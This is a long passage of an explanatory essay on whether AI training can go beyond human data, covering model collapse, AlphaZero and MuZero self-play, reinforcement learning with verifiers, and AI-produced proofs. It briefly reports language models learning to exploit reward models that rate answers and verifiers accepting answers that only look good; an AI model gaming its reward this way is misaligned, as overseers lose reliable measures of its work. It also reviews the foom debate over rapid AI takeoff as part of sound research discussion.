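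The change of aim also matters, because the collapse experiments count a model as failing if its output stops resembling the original data. A model that learns to write only correct programs no longer reproduces people's mistakes, so its output is less varied and less human, but it is a better programmer. Reinforcement learning is meant to narrow a model's output in this way. Even a closed loop need not end in nonsense. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive generations of simple networks can settle on well-structured data, although the theory so far covers only linear networks.

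Variety still helps a model find better answers. Suppose the quality of a model's attempts follows a bell curve. The best of 50 attempts is then on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value, that advantage shrinks to 1.36 of the original standard deviations, and at 2 per cent to about 0.3. A loop that improves by selecting its best attempts therefore slows down as the attempts become more alike, unless the average rises enough to compensate.

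The experiments are evidence against two practices. One is training on a mostly synthetic web without filtering it, which would slow learning and lose rare facts. The other is training repeatedly on unchecked text from the latest model without keeping the older data. Developers can avoid both by archiving older data, filtering what they collect and adding fresh data.

The harder case is work whose quality nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a research direction, forming a political strategy or writing a novel. The verifier is usually another model, which may well have been trained on the same data and favor the same kinds of output. AI research includes some of this work. A system can test whether a new training method lowers the loss, but it can't easily tell whether an idea it rejected would have worked after two years of development. If each generation of models is trained on proposals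 that the previous one rated highly, the loop resembles the one that Qiao and colleagues studied, and unusual ideas could disappear even as the average rating rises.

Reliable tests at the end of the process would not bring those ideas back. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, examined a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements for each of 71 samples. A first step selected the measurements that seemed most relevant, and a second step fitted a model to them. When the first step relied on labels that had passed through several generations of models, it chose worse measurements, and predictions were worse even if the second step used only real labels. A research programme could go wrong in a similar way by running sound experiments on a shrinking set of ideas.

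This part of the warning is an extrapolation from small statistical models and image generators to research judgement, and there are possible remedies. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by combining the standards of several institutions without pooling their raw data, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) favours using several different models instead of one. Developers could also use some computing power to test proposals that the judge rates poorly, then use the results to correct the judge. Running those tests and asking human experts both take time, so a loop that depends on such judgements would run more slowly than one in which a computer can check every answer.

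## AlphaZero and learning without human examples

Board games are the clearest example of a training loop in which a computer can check every result. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules and games against itself. It beat DeepMind's earlier Go programs, which had studied human games. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. The two programs show that a machine can surpass people without human examples, but it is much less clear how many other kinds of work machines could learn this way.

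### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program improves on the network's proposals by searching through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

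Q + k × P × √T / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimated result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and n is the number of those simulations. T is the number of simulations that have tried any move from that position, and the constant k sets how widely the search explores. The second part is large for moves that have a high probability but few simulations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value is included in Q for every move along the path.

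The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program uses π to choose its move, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends and the rules give the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game then becomes a training example. The training procedure adjusts the parameters, θ, to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

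The first term measures how far the network's estimate was from the actual result. The second, a sum over all moves, measures how poorly the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third is a form of weight decay, and the constant c sets its strength. The second term has the same form as pretraining loss, but the target comes from the search instead of a human author.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, while the search spends 10, 80 and 10 per cent of its simulations on them. The middle term of the loss is then 1.19, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network matched the search exactly. Training moves the network's probabilities toward the search's proportions, and the improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

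### Why search gives better targets

Training the network to match its own probabilities would change nothing, because the middle term is already at its minimum when p equals the target. The search adds information by using the rules to work out what follows from each move. Even a crude evaluation is more reliable a few moves later, when one side has captured a group of stones or the game is over. The search also averages hundreds of evaluations. Silver, Hubert and colleagues note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that their errors tend to cancel out. The results of finished games keep the estimates accurate. Without them, the network and the search could both produce the same false judgement indefinitely.

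Search raised the Elo rating of the final version of AlphaGo Zero from 3,055, when it simply played the move its network gave the highest probability, to 5,185. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Training had built into the network much of the skill that once required search. Without search, the network was almost as strong as the 2015 program that beat the European champion, which was rated 3,144 and used search on 176 graphics processors.

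MuZero, a later DeepMind program, allowed a more direct test. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced MuZero's search-based training with a standard method that uses no search. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the altered program learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score, though part of the gap may be because it also played without search. Another experiment varied only the amount of search during training. Six simulations per move were enough for rapid learning, and more simulations led to much higher scores.

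The rules of Go already determine which moves are good, just as the number 2^67 − 1 determines its own factors, but finding either takes computation. Self-play does this computation for Go and turns the results into examples a network can learn from.

### Results in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after several months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

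That score overstates the benefit of training without human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same games, the new one was rated about 1,200 Elo points higher. For a fairer comparison, they trained a copy of the new network on human games. This copy predicted experts' moves better and played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day.

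A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals online, by 89–11. Master had the same network design and learning algorithm, but it started from human games and used some handcrafted features. Human examples had helped the earlier programs at first but gave them no lasting advantage.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to choose previously unknown variations over them. It didn't learn about ladders until late in training, although human beginners study these long capturing sequences early.

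Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published AlphaZero's final results in 2018:

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games |

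Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs with evaluation methods that people had designed and refined over many years. AlphaZero's chess result against Stockfish amounts to a lead of only about 50 Elo points, because draws are common at that level, but AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

The short training times depended on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, which DeepMind used to generate the games. Nine hours of chess training therefore used about five chip-years for self-play alone.

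### What the games provided

These programs learned from a large amount of data. A person who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000, while AlphaGo Zero's longer run used 160 times as many. The programs were able to replace scarce human data with computer-generated data because they had exact rules, a simulator that was fast and used little compute, an unambiguous result for each game, and an opponent that was always as strong as they were.

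MuZero learns to play games without being told the rules. It learns a model that takes an internal summary of the position and a possible move, then predicts the next summary, any immediate reward, the likely result and the best next moves. MuZero uses this model to search ahead. The summary does not have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set records across 57 Atari video games. In Atari, however, extra search during play helped only a little and stopped helping at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

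MuZero still needed an environment to practise in. For its best Atari results it used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames a second. Another version reran the search on old games with the latest network, which gave it new training targets without new play. It needed only 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of play, though that is still a lot for one simple video game. Its median score was 731 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 2,041 per cent for the full version.

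Learning from millions of attempts becomes impractical without a fast simulator. If each attempt at a task took an hour, and nobody could speed it up or run several at once, 4.9 million attempts would take 560 years.

Even Go needed adjusted scoring rules to give an unambiguous result. Under the usual rules, the score is unclear if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any position. Most skilled work has no comparable scoring rule. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a 2026 essay, argues that automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand.

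An equal opponent matters because the learner gains the most information from a game when the result is uncertain. A game between equals provides one bit of information, while a game that the learner has a 1 per cent chance of winning provides only 0.08 bits on average. Self-play automatically keeps the two sides evenly matched, from the first random moves to superhuman play. In a field without opponents, such as mathematics, the learner needs another source of problems at the right level of difficulty.

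### StarCraft and the need for human examples

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build an economy and command armies in real time. It has exact rules, a simulator and a clear winner, yet self-play from random moves failed badly. Players see only part of the map, and there are about 10^26 possible actions at each step, compared with at most 362 in Go. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the difficulty. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because using them well takes thousands of correct steps that random experimentation will almost never find.

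Their program, AlphaStar, therefore began by imitating recorded human games. The team measured the value of those games in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of armies. On the rating scale below, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
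| Also a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| Also a reward for following sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

Human games were therefore much more than a starting point. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, and using human play to guide it added another 520. But each run was fairly short, so the score of 149 does not prove that StarCraft is impossible to learn without human games.

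Training a program only against its latest copy also worked less well in StarCraft than in Go. StarCraft strategies can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so a program can keep changing without getting better. In the simplified test, a program trained this way earned almost the same rating as one trained against a mixture of current and past opponents, but it lost the ability to beat some of its earlier versions. Its average win rate against its worst past opponent was 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the program trained on the mixture. For the full system, Vinyals and colleagues built a league that included programs trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

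After learning only by imitating human games, AlphaStar was better than 84 per cent of ranked human players. After 44 days of league training, it was better than 99.8 per cent, which is grandmaster level but not clearly better than the best people. A fixed collection of human games was enough to support much further learning. Language models trained by reward follow a similar path, starting from human text instead of game records.

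### The 2017 dispute over rapid takeoff

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had begun in 2008 about "foom", a very fast jump in the ability of a single AI system. Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected a better basic design to matter more.

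Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate about rapid AI improvement. The program had become stronger without relying on centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory had built it from a few simple parts. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level, without any AI improving itself.

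Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He expected sceptics to fall back on the claim that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks. He called this claim, which is close to the objection about data, a dangerous assumption because people learn such facts from one another.

Hanson replied that the question was how quickly one system could surpass everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple and powerful tool, like linear regression or a sorting algorithm. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, he argued, so one more tool is weak evidence about whether a few would ever be enough for a broadly capable system. He thought the complexity of broadly capable systems would turn out to be better evidence.

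Language models have since provided some of that evidence, and it is mixed. Their basic code is short and works across many subjects, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but they got their breadth from enormous amounts of human writing and computing power, which fits Hanson's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions in the original debate, judges that Hanson probably did slightly better overall. It credits Yudkowsky with rejecting Cyc, a hand-built database of knowledge that Hanson had thought promising, and credits Hanson with seeing that improvements would spread easily between projects.

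AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that human knowledge need not limit progress in a closed system with a clear score, but it is only weak evidence about how fast an AI could learn things it has to find out from the world.

### Transferring a network and transferring an algorithm

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of three games, starting from random parameters, although AlphaZero is often described as one program that plays all three. The chess network could not play Go, because its input is an 8 × 8 board and its output covers 4,672 possible moves, whereas Go needs a 19 × 19 board and 362 moves. DeepMind used the same learning algorithm for each game, with the same settings except for the amount of random exploration and the learning-rate schedule. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general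 and strong.

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that trained networks often transfer poorly to new tasks, but learning algorithms transfer well. The transformer was designed for language and now handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, yet people can use it to understand string theory. He concludes that if AI researchers inside a data centre invent an algorithm that learns from little data, it will probably work on real jobs too, provided it does not look highly specialised. Developers could test it on unfamiliar digital tasks before trying it elsewhere.

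AlphaZero supports only part of this conclusion, because an algorithm can transfer very well among tasks that meet its assumptions and still fail on others. Chess, shogi and Go all have two opposing players, no hidden information and an exact simulator. To extend the method to Atari, human researchers had to develop a new way of learning the rules, and for StarCraft they built a different system that relied on games played by people.

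Transferring an algorithm to a new task also does not transfer what it has learned. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero needed 44 million games for chess and another 24 million for shogi. Davidson's argument requires the ability to learn *from little data* to carry over as well. The data-efficient version of MuZero is better evidence for that, since the same method needed less data across 57 quite different video games, though all of them ran in a simulator.

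AI research meets some of AlphaZero's conditions, at least in small experiments. If each training run took an hour on one chip, a company with 100,000 chips could complete 4.9 million runs in about two days. But if each run occupied all of those chips for months, the company could complete only a few a year. AI systems could therefore learn quickly by trial and error about methods whose value shows in small experiments, but much more slowly about those whose value appears only at full scale.

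## Reinforcement learning for language models

In games the rules determine the score, but for a language model the score comes from a verifier, such as a program that compares the model's answer with the known solution or runs the model's code. Developers now use this kind of reinforcement learning heavily for mathematics and programming.

### Rewards from a verifier

In a common version of the method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training procedure then calculates how each answer compares with the rest of its group:

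A = (r − m)/s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes every token of an answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative, in proportion to the size of A.

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If six of the eight are correct later in training, A is 0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one, so training now pushes hardest against the remaining mistakes. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every answer earns the average reward and the model learns nothing. When the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it can learn from about 8 per cent of its groups of eight answers. When it solves a problem once in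 a million attempts, it can learn from only one group in 125,000.

An early public demonstration was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. The company applied this kind of training directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a set format. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

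R1-Zero did, however, start from a model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company acknowledged that some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the version it released as a product, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning to the training data.

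### Checking and solving

Training of this kind needs a verifier that can recognise good answers more reliably than the model can produce them. Many problems meet this requirement. A logic puzzle with 50 yes-or-no unknowns has about 10^15 possible answers, but checking one takes a single pass through the conditions.

Computer scientists long assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles of this type must grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. In October 2026, OpenAI's models disproved this assumption, called the exponential time hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof. In theory, solving these puzzles is therefore closer in difficulty to checking a solution than most experts believed. But 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, notes that finding practical algorithms will take much more research, and until then checking still takes far less computation than solving.

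Each kind of verifier still needs something from people, and each can accept bad work:

| Verifier | What people usually supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a known answer | Problems that somebody has already solved | Wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer |
| Software tests | A program and its tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Formal proof checker | A precise statement of the theorem | A statement that differs from the intended one |
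| Model trained on human ratings | Many ratings | Answers that only look good |

The last kind is the weakest. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called such a model "just a vibe check" in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in August 2024. Karpathy said that a language model soon learns to exploit it, so the training can't run for long. He also said that nobody had yet convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, because it is hard to define an objective reward for tasks such as summarising an article.

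Checking work can even be harder than producing it. A programmer can write a plausible security system in a day, but a reviewer who wants to be sure it is safe has to rule out every possible attack. Similarly, a ten-year business plan can't be fully tested until the ten years have passed.

### Models that set their own tasks

Most verifiers need problems, and people have usually written them. *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, describes a model that writes its own problems. It invents short Python programs and turns each into one of three exercises: predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to check the answer.

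The same model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. The reward is 0 if the model always or never solves the problem. Otherwise it is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved four times in eight earns 0.5. This keeps the problems difficult but solvable, much as an equal opponent in self-play keeps games difficult but winnable.

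Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although all the exercises were about code. Its average on coding tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent. The "zero" in the name refers only to human-written exercises, since the model had already learned from trillions of tokens in pretraining. Later systems extend the idea to other tasks, and all of them still start from a pretrained model:

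| System | Task it sets | Check | Other human-made material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero (2025) | Puzzles about short programs | Running the code | The Python language |
| R-Zero (2025) | Mathematics questions | Majority vote among the model's own answers | None |
| Self-play SWE-RL (December 2025) | Repairing bugs it has planted | Software tests | Real software projects |
| Dr. Zero (2026) | Questions that require a search | Agreement with the answer its question-writer supplied | A searchable collection of documents |

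R-Zero relies least on human-made material, but its check, a majority vote among the model's own answers, is the least reliable. The share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds as the questions became harder. When the model's most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Checking answers by running code avoids this problem, but only for questions that code can settle.

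### New ability or better use of old ability

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it might only make the model choose good approaches that it already knew more often. If it does only the latter, human text still limits what the model can do, and more reinforcement learning would only bring the model closer to that limit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence for the latter.

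They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, a pretrained model may have a 2 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems. Reward training raises the chance to 90 per cent on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63 per cent of the problems on average and the original solves 2 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the original solves over 99 per cent and the trained model solves 70 per cent. The original overtakes the trained model at about 60 attempts.

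Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts before reward training than after it. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single attempts from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but steadily lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. The original model also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's reasoning expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

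In mathematics, the verifier checks only the final answer, so lucky guesses could in principle explain the result. The team therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 school-level problems that the original model rarely solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the similar results in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests.

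*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, offers further evidence that some gains come from abilities the model already had. Training one of Alibaba's Qwen models with random rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out an existing ability. They did little for models from other families, however, so Qwen is a poor basis for general conclusions. Most of the models Yue and colleagues tested were also Qwen models.

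Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Researchers at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025) by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from five fields. On some logic puzzles, the trained model succeeded almost every time, while the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original was weak, and sometimes shrank in mathematics, where the original was already strong. Other researchers taught models simple operations on text and then rewarded them for combining two at a time. The models then solved problems that required combining more than two, which supports the idea that training with rewards can build new skills from old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the same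 for training that arranges problems in a sequence.

The two sets of results are compatible. Short training on problems that a model can sometimes solve mainly makes it solve them more often, while longer training on varied problems can let it reach solutions that it would otherwise never have produced. Pass@k also becomes less meaningful for long solutions. If a model gives each correct token of a 10,000-token proof a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of writing the whole proof is about 10^−458. At 99.99 per cent per token, it is 37 per cent. No computer could have found the proof by sampling from the original model, even if training could be said to have merely brought out a proof that was already possible.

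### Proofs that nobody had written

Open mathematical problems are a more direct test of whether models can go beyond human text, since there is no solution to copy. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is that a wave can focus very sharply only for a moment.

A thin spherical wave moving inwards in three dimensions, with a starting radius of 1 and a thickness of 0.01, shows the difference. Its concentration here means the cube of its height, added up over all of space. Ignoring constant factors, its height and concentration are both about 100 times their starting values when it reaches the centre. But it stays there for about a hundredth of the time it took to arrive, so its average concentration over the whole period is only about five times the starting value. If the wave is a tenth as thick, the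 peak concentration rises to about 1,000 times the starting value, but the average rises to only about seven times.

The conjecture is that no arrangement of waves can do much worse. As δ, the size of the finest detail in the starting wave, shrinks, the average concentration grows more slowly than any fixed power of 1/δ. In other dimensions, the measure uses a different power of the height.

Proving this also settled the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. The conjecture is relevant to waves because thin beams that travel in straight lines can combine to form them. If beams in many directions could overlap too heavily, they would form a wave that stayed focused for too long.

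Human mathematicians had made partial progress on both problems. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. Tao's *Rotating needles in space* (2026) is a non-technical account of the work that led to the Kakeya proof. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension. According to 爱范儿, its proof uses a new auxiliary partial differential equation, which is an extra equation about rates of change.

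The model produced the proof in ordinary mathematical language on 18 October. By the next day OpenAI also had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The company released both on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data" that mathematicians still have to turn into understanding.

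This was one of many such results. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) also lists a September proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 and that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems attempted. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If failed attempts used the same amount, each published result took about 32 hours in total.

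These proofs are strong evidence against the claim that a model cannot surpass the people whose writing it learned from. The human text contained the definitions, related theorems and earlier methods, but not the proofs. It is less clear how much of the skill came from reinforcement learning. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had published almost nothing about the model's design and training, or about how it used Lean.

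The supply of checkable mathematics is also growing quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a group of Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 11 days. Two months later, the same task took 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Each translated theorem can become a training problem with a reliable check.

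A proof checker confirms only the exact statement it receives. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many such spaces.

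Success in mathematics does not automatically speed up AI development. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a result on matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in AI training. The result shows that the work of multiplying n × n matrices need grow no faster than about n^2.25, compared with n^3 for the schoolbook method. But earlier methods with low exponents had overheads too large for them to be useful on matrices of practical size.

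### Information per attempt

A verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit of information, however long the answer. In pretraining, at a loss of 2 nats per token, each token contains on average about 2.9 bits that the model did not predict. Reading 10,000 tokens of human text therefore provides about 29,000 bits, compared with at most one bit from a verdict on an answer of the same length. Much of the information in text is of little use, such as a stranger's name or an arbitrary choice of words, but the difference is still very large.

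DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each. The verdicts on those 5.3 million answers contained at most one bit each, or about 0.67 megabytes in total. That is too little to teach the model a large body of facts, but it could greatly change how the model used what it already knew, since choosing the best of 1,000 possible methods takes only about 10 bits.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. If each attempt takes eight hours, one copy of a model can make only 90 attempts in 30 days, and 1,000 copies can collect at most 90,000 bits. The verdict also doesn't show which of the thousands of steps caused the success or failure.

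Developers can get more information from each attempt by scoring intermediate steps or letting the model read error messages. Davidson's essay for Forethought mentions a newer approach, on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information, such as the correct answer, guides the copy without it. The guided copy gets feedback at every token. Developers still need a source for the extra information, but one error message can contain far more than a single bit.

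### The supply of training environments

To practise a complex task, a model needs an environment, which is a simulated workplace with tools, a task and a way to score the result. In software, developers often take a real program, remove a feature or introduce a fault, ask the model to restore or fix it, and score the result by running the program's tests. This turns existing human work into exercises without anyone having to write out the solution.

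Automation makes some of these exercises very cheap. In 2025, the SWE-smith project generated about 50,000 tasks from 128 open-source software projects. But harder and more realistic environments take skilled labour. People in the business told Epoch AI in early 2026 that a typical task cost between $200 and $2,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Leading AI companies can afford this, so the harder problem is building tasks that are varied, realistic and difficult to cheat.

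Existing software provides many training environments for ordinary programming but far fewer for running a research group or negotiating a contract. Davidson thinks that even for AI research, developers might have to build environments for most parts of the work if skills learned from rewards continue to transfer poorly to other tasks. But checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so AI systems could eventually build many of these environments themselves.

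### Work that is hard to grade

Better graders could extend reinforcement learning beyond answers that a program can check. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs written in ordinary language and another to write them. The company started with proofs that human experts had scored, and also trained the grader not to invent faults. The resulting system, DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), reached gold-medal level on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A small amount of expert grading supported a much larger amount of training. But experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and many other fields lack that level of agreement about what counts as good work.

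OpenAI's proofs suggest that skill in a checked part of a task may not carry over to an unchecked part. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for much of her career, said the paper read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had so far understood hardly any of the released proofs. A proof checker rewards only correctness, so training against one doesn't encourage a model to write clear explanations.

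Epoch AI tested six recent models on less tidy work, using tasks from its own research, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models, however, reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

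In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness if developers want models to grade one another. Epoch AI tested the models only on its own kind of work, and a score of 82 per cent is already high enough to be useful to many employers. Still, the results suggest that high benchmark scores overstate how well current models do the parts of research that depend on judgement.

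### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the broadest case for this approach in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that AI companies had used or would soon use most of the human data that could improve their strongest models, and that human data could not contain discoveries people had yet to make. They concluded that future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

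Silver and Sutton want such systems to learn continuously over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They also want rewards to come from measured results. A human judge who rates a cake recipe without baking it can reward only what already sounds good, and so would miss a recipe that sounds bad but tastes good. A health assistant could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate, and a teaching assistant from exam results. Users would say what they wanted, and the system would learn which measurements best matched their satisfaction.

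This would relieve the shortage of human text, but the new data would arrive only as fast as the results did. A health assistant with a million users could collect 52 million weekly results in a year, more than the 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's longer run. But if a treatment took three months to show its effect, the assistant could learn from the result and try a better treatment only four times a year, no matter how many users it had.

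## Images, video and recordings of people at work

People record far more than they write, so a shortage of text would matter much less if a language model could learn reasoning or skilled work from photographs, video and recordings of people doing their jobs. In most experiments so far, however, training on video has done little to improve a model's use of language. Recordings that developers commission for a particular purpose look more useful, but they take time to make.

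### Counting pictures and footage

Comparing video with text requires deciding how many text tokens an image counts as. A model reads an image by converting it into a list of codes, and the length of that list varies widely. Meta's Chameleon uses 1,024 codes for a 512 × 512 pixel image. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by Epoch AI, cites a method that needs only 32 codes for a smaller image. Each of those codes is one of 2^11 possibilities, while a text token is typically one of 2^16, so the 32 codes are equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. Epoch AI used 22 tokens as its central guess for an image or a second of video, with a range from 2 to 290.

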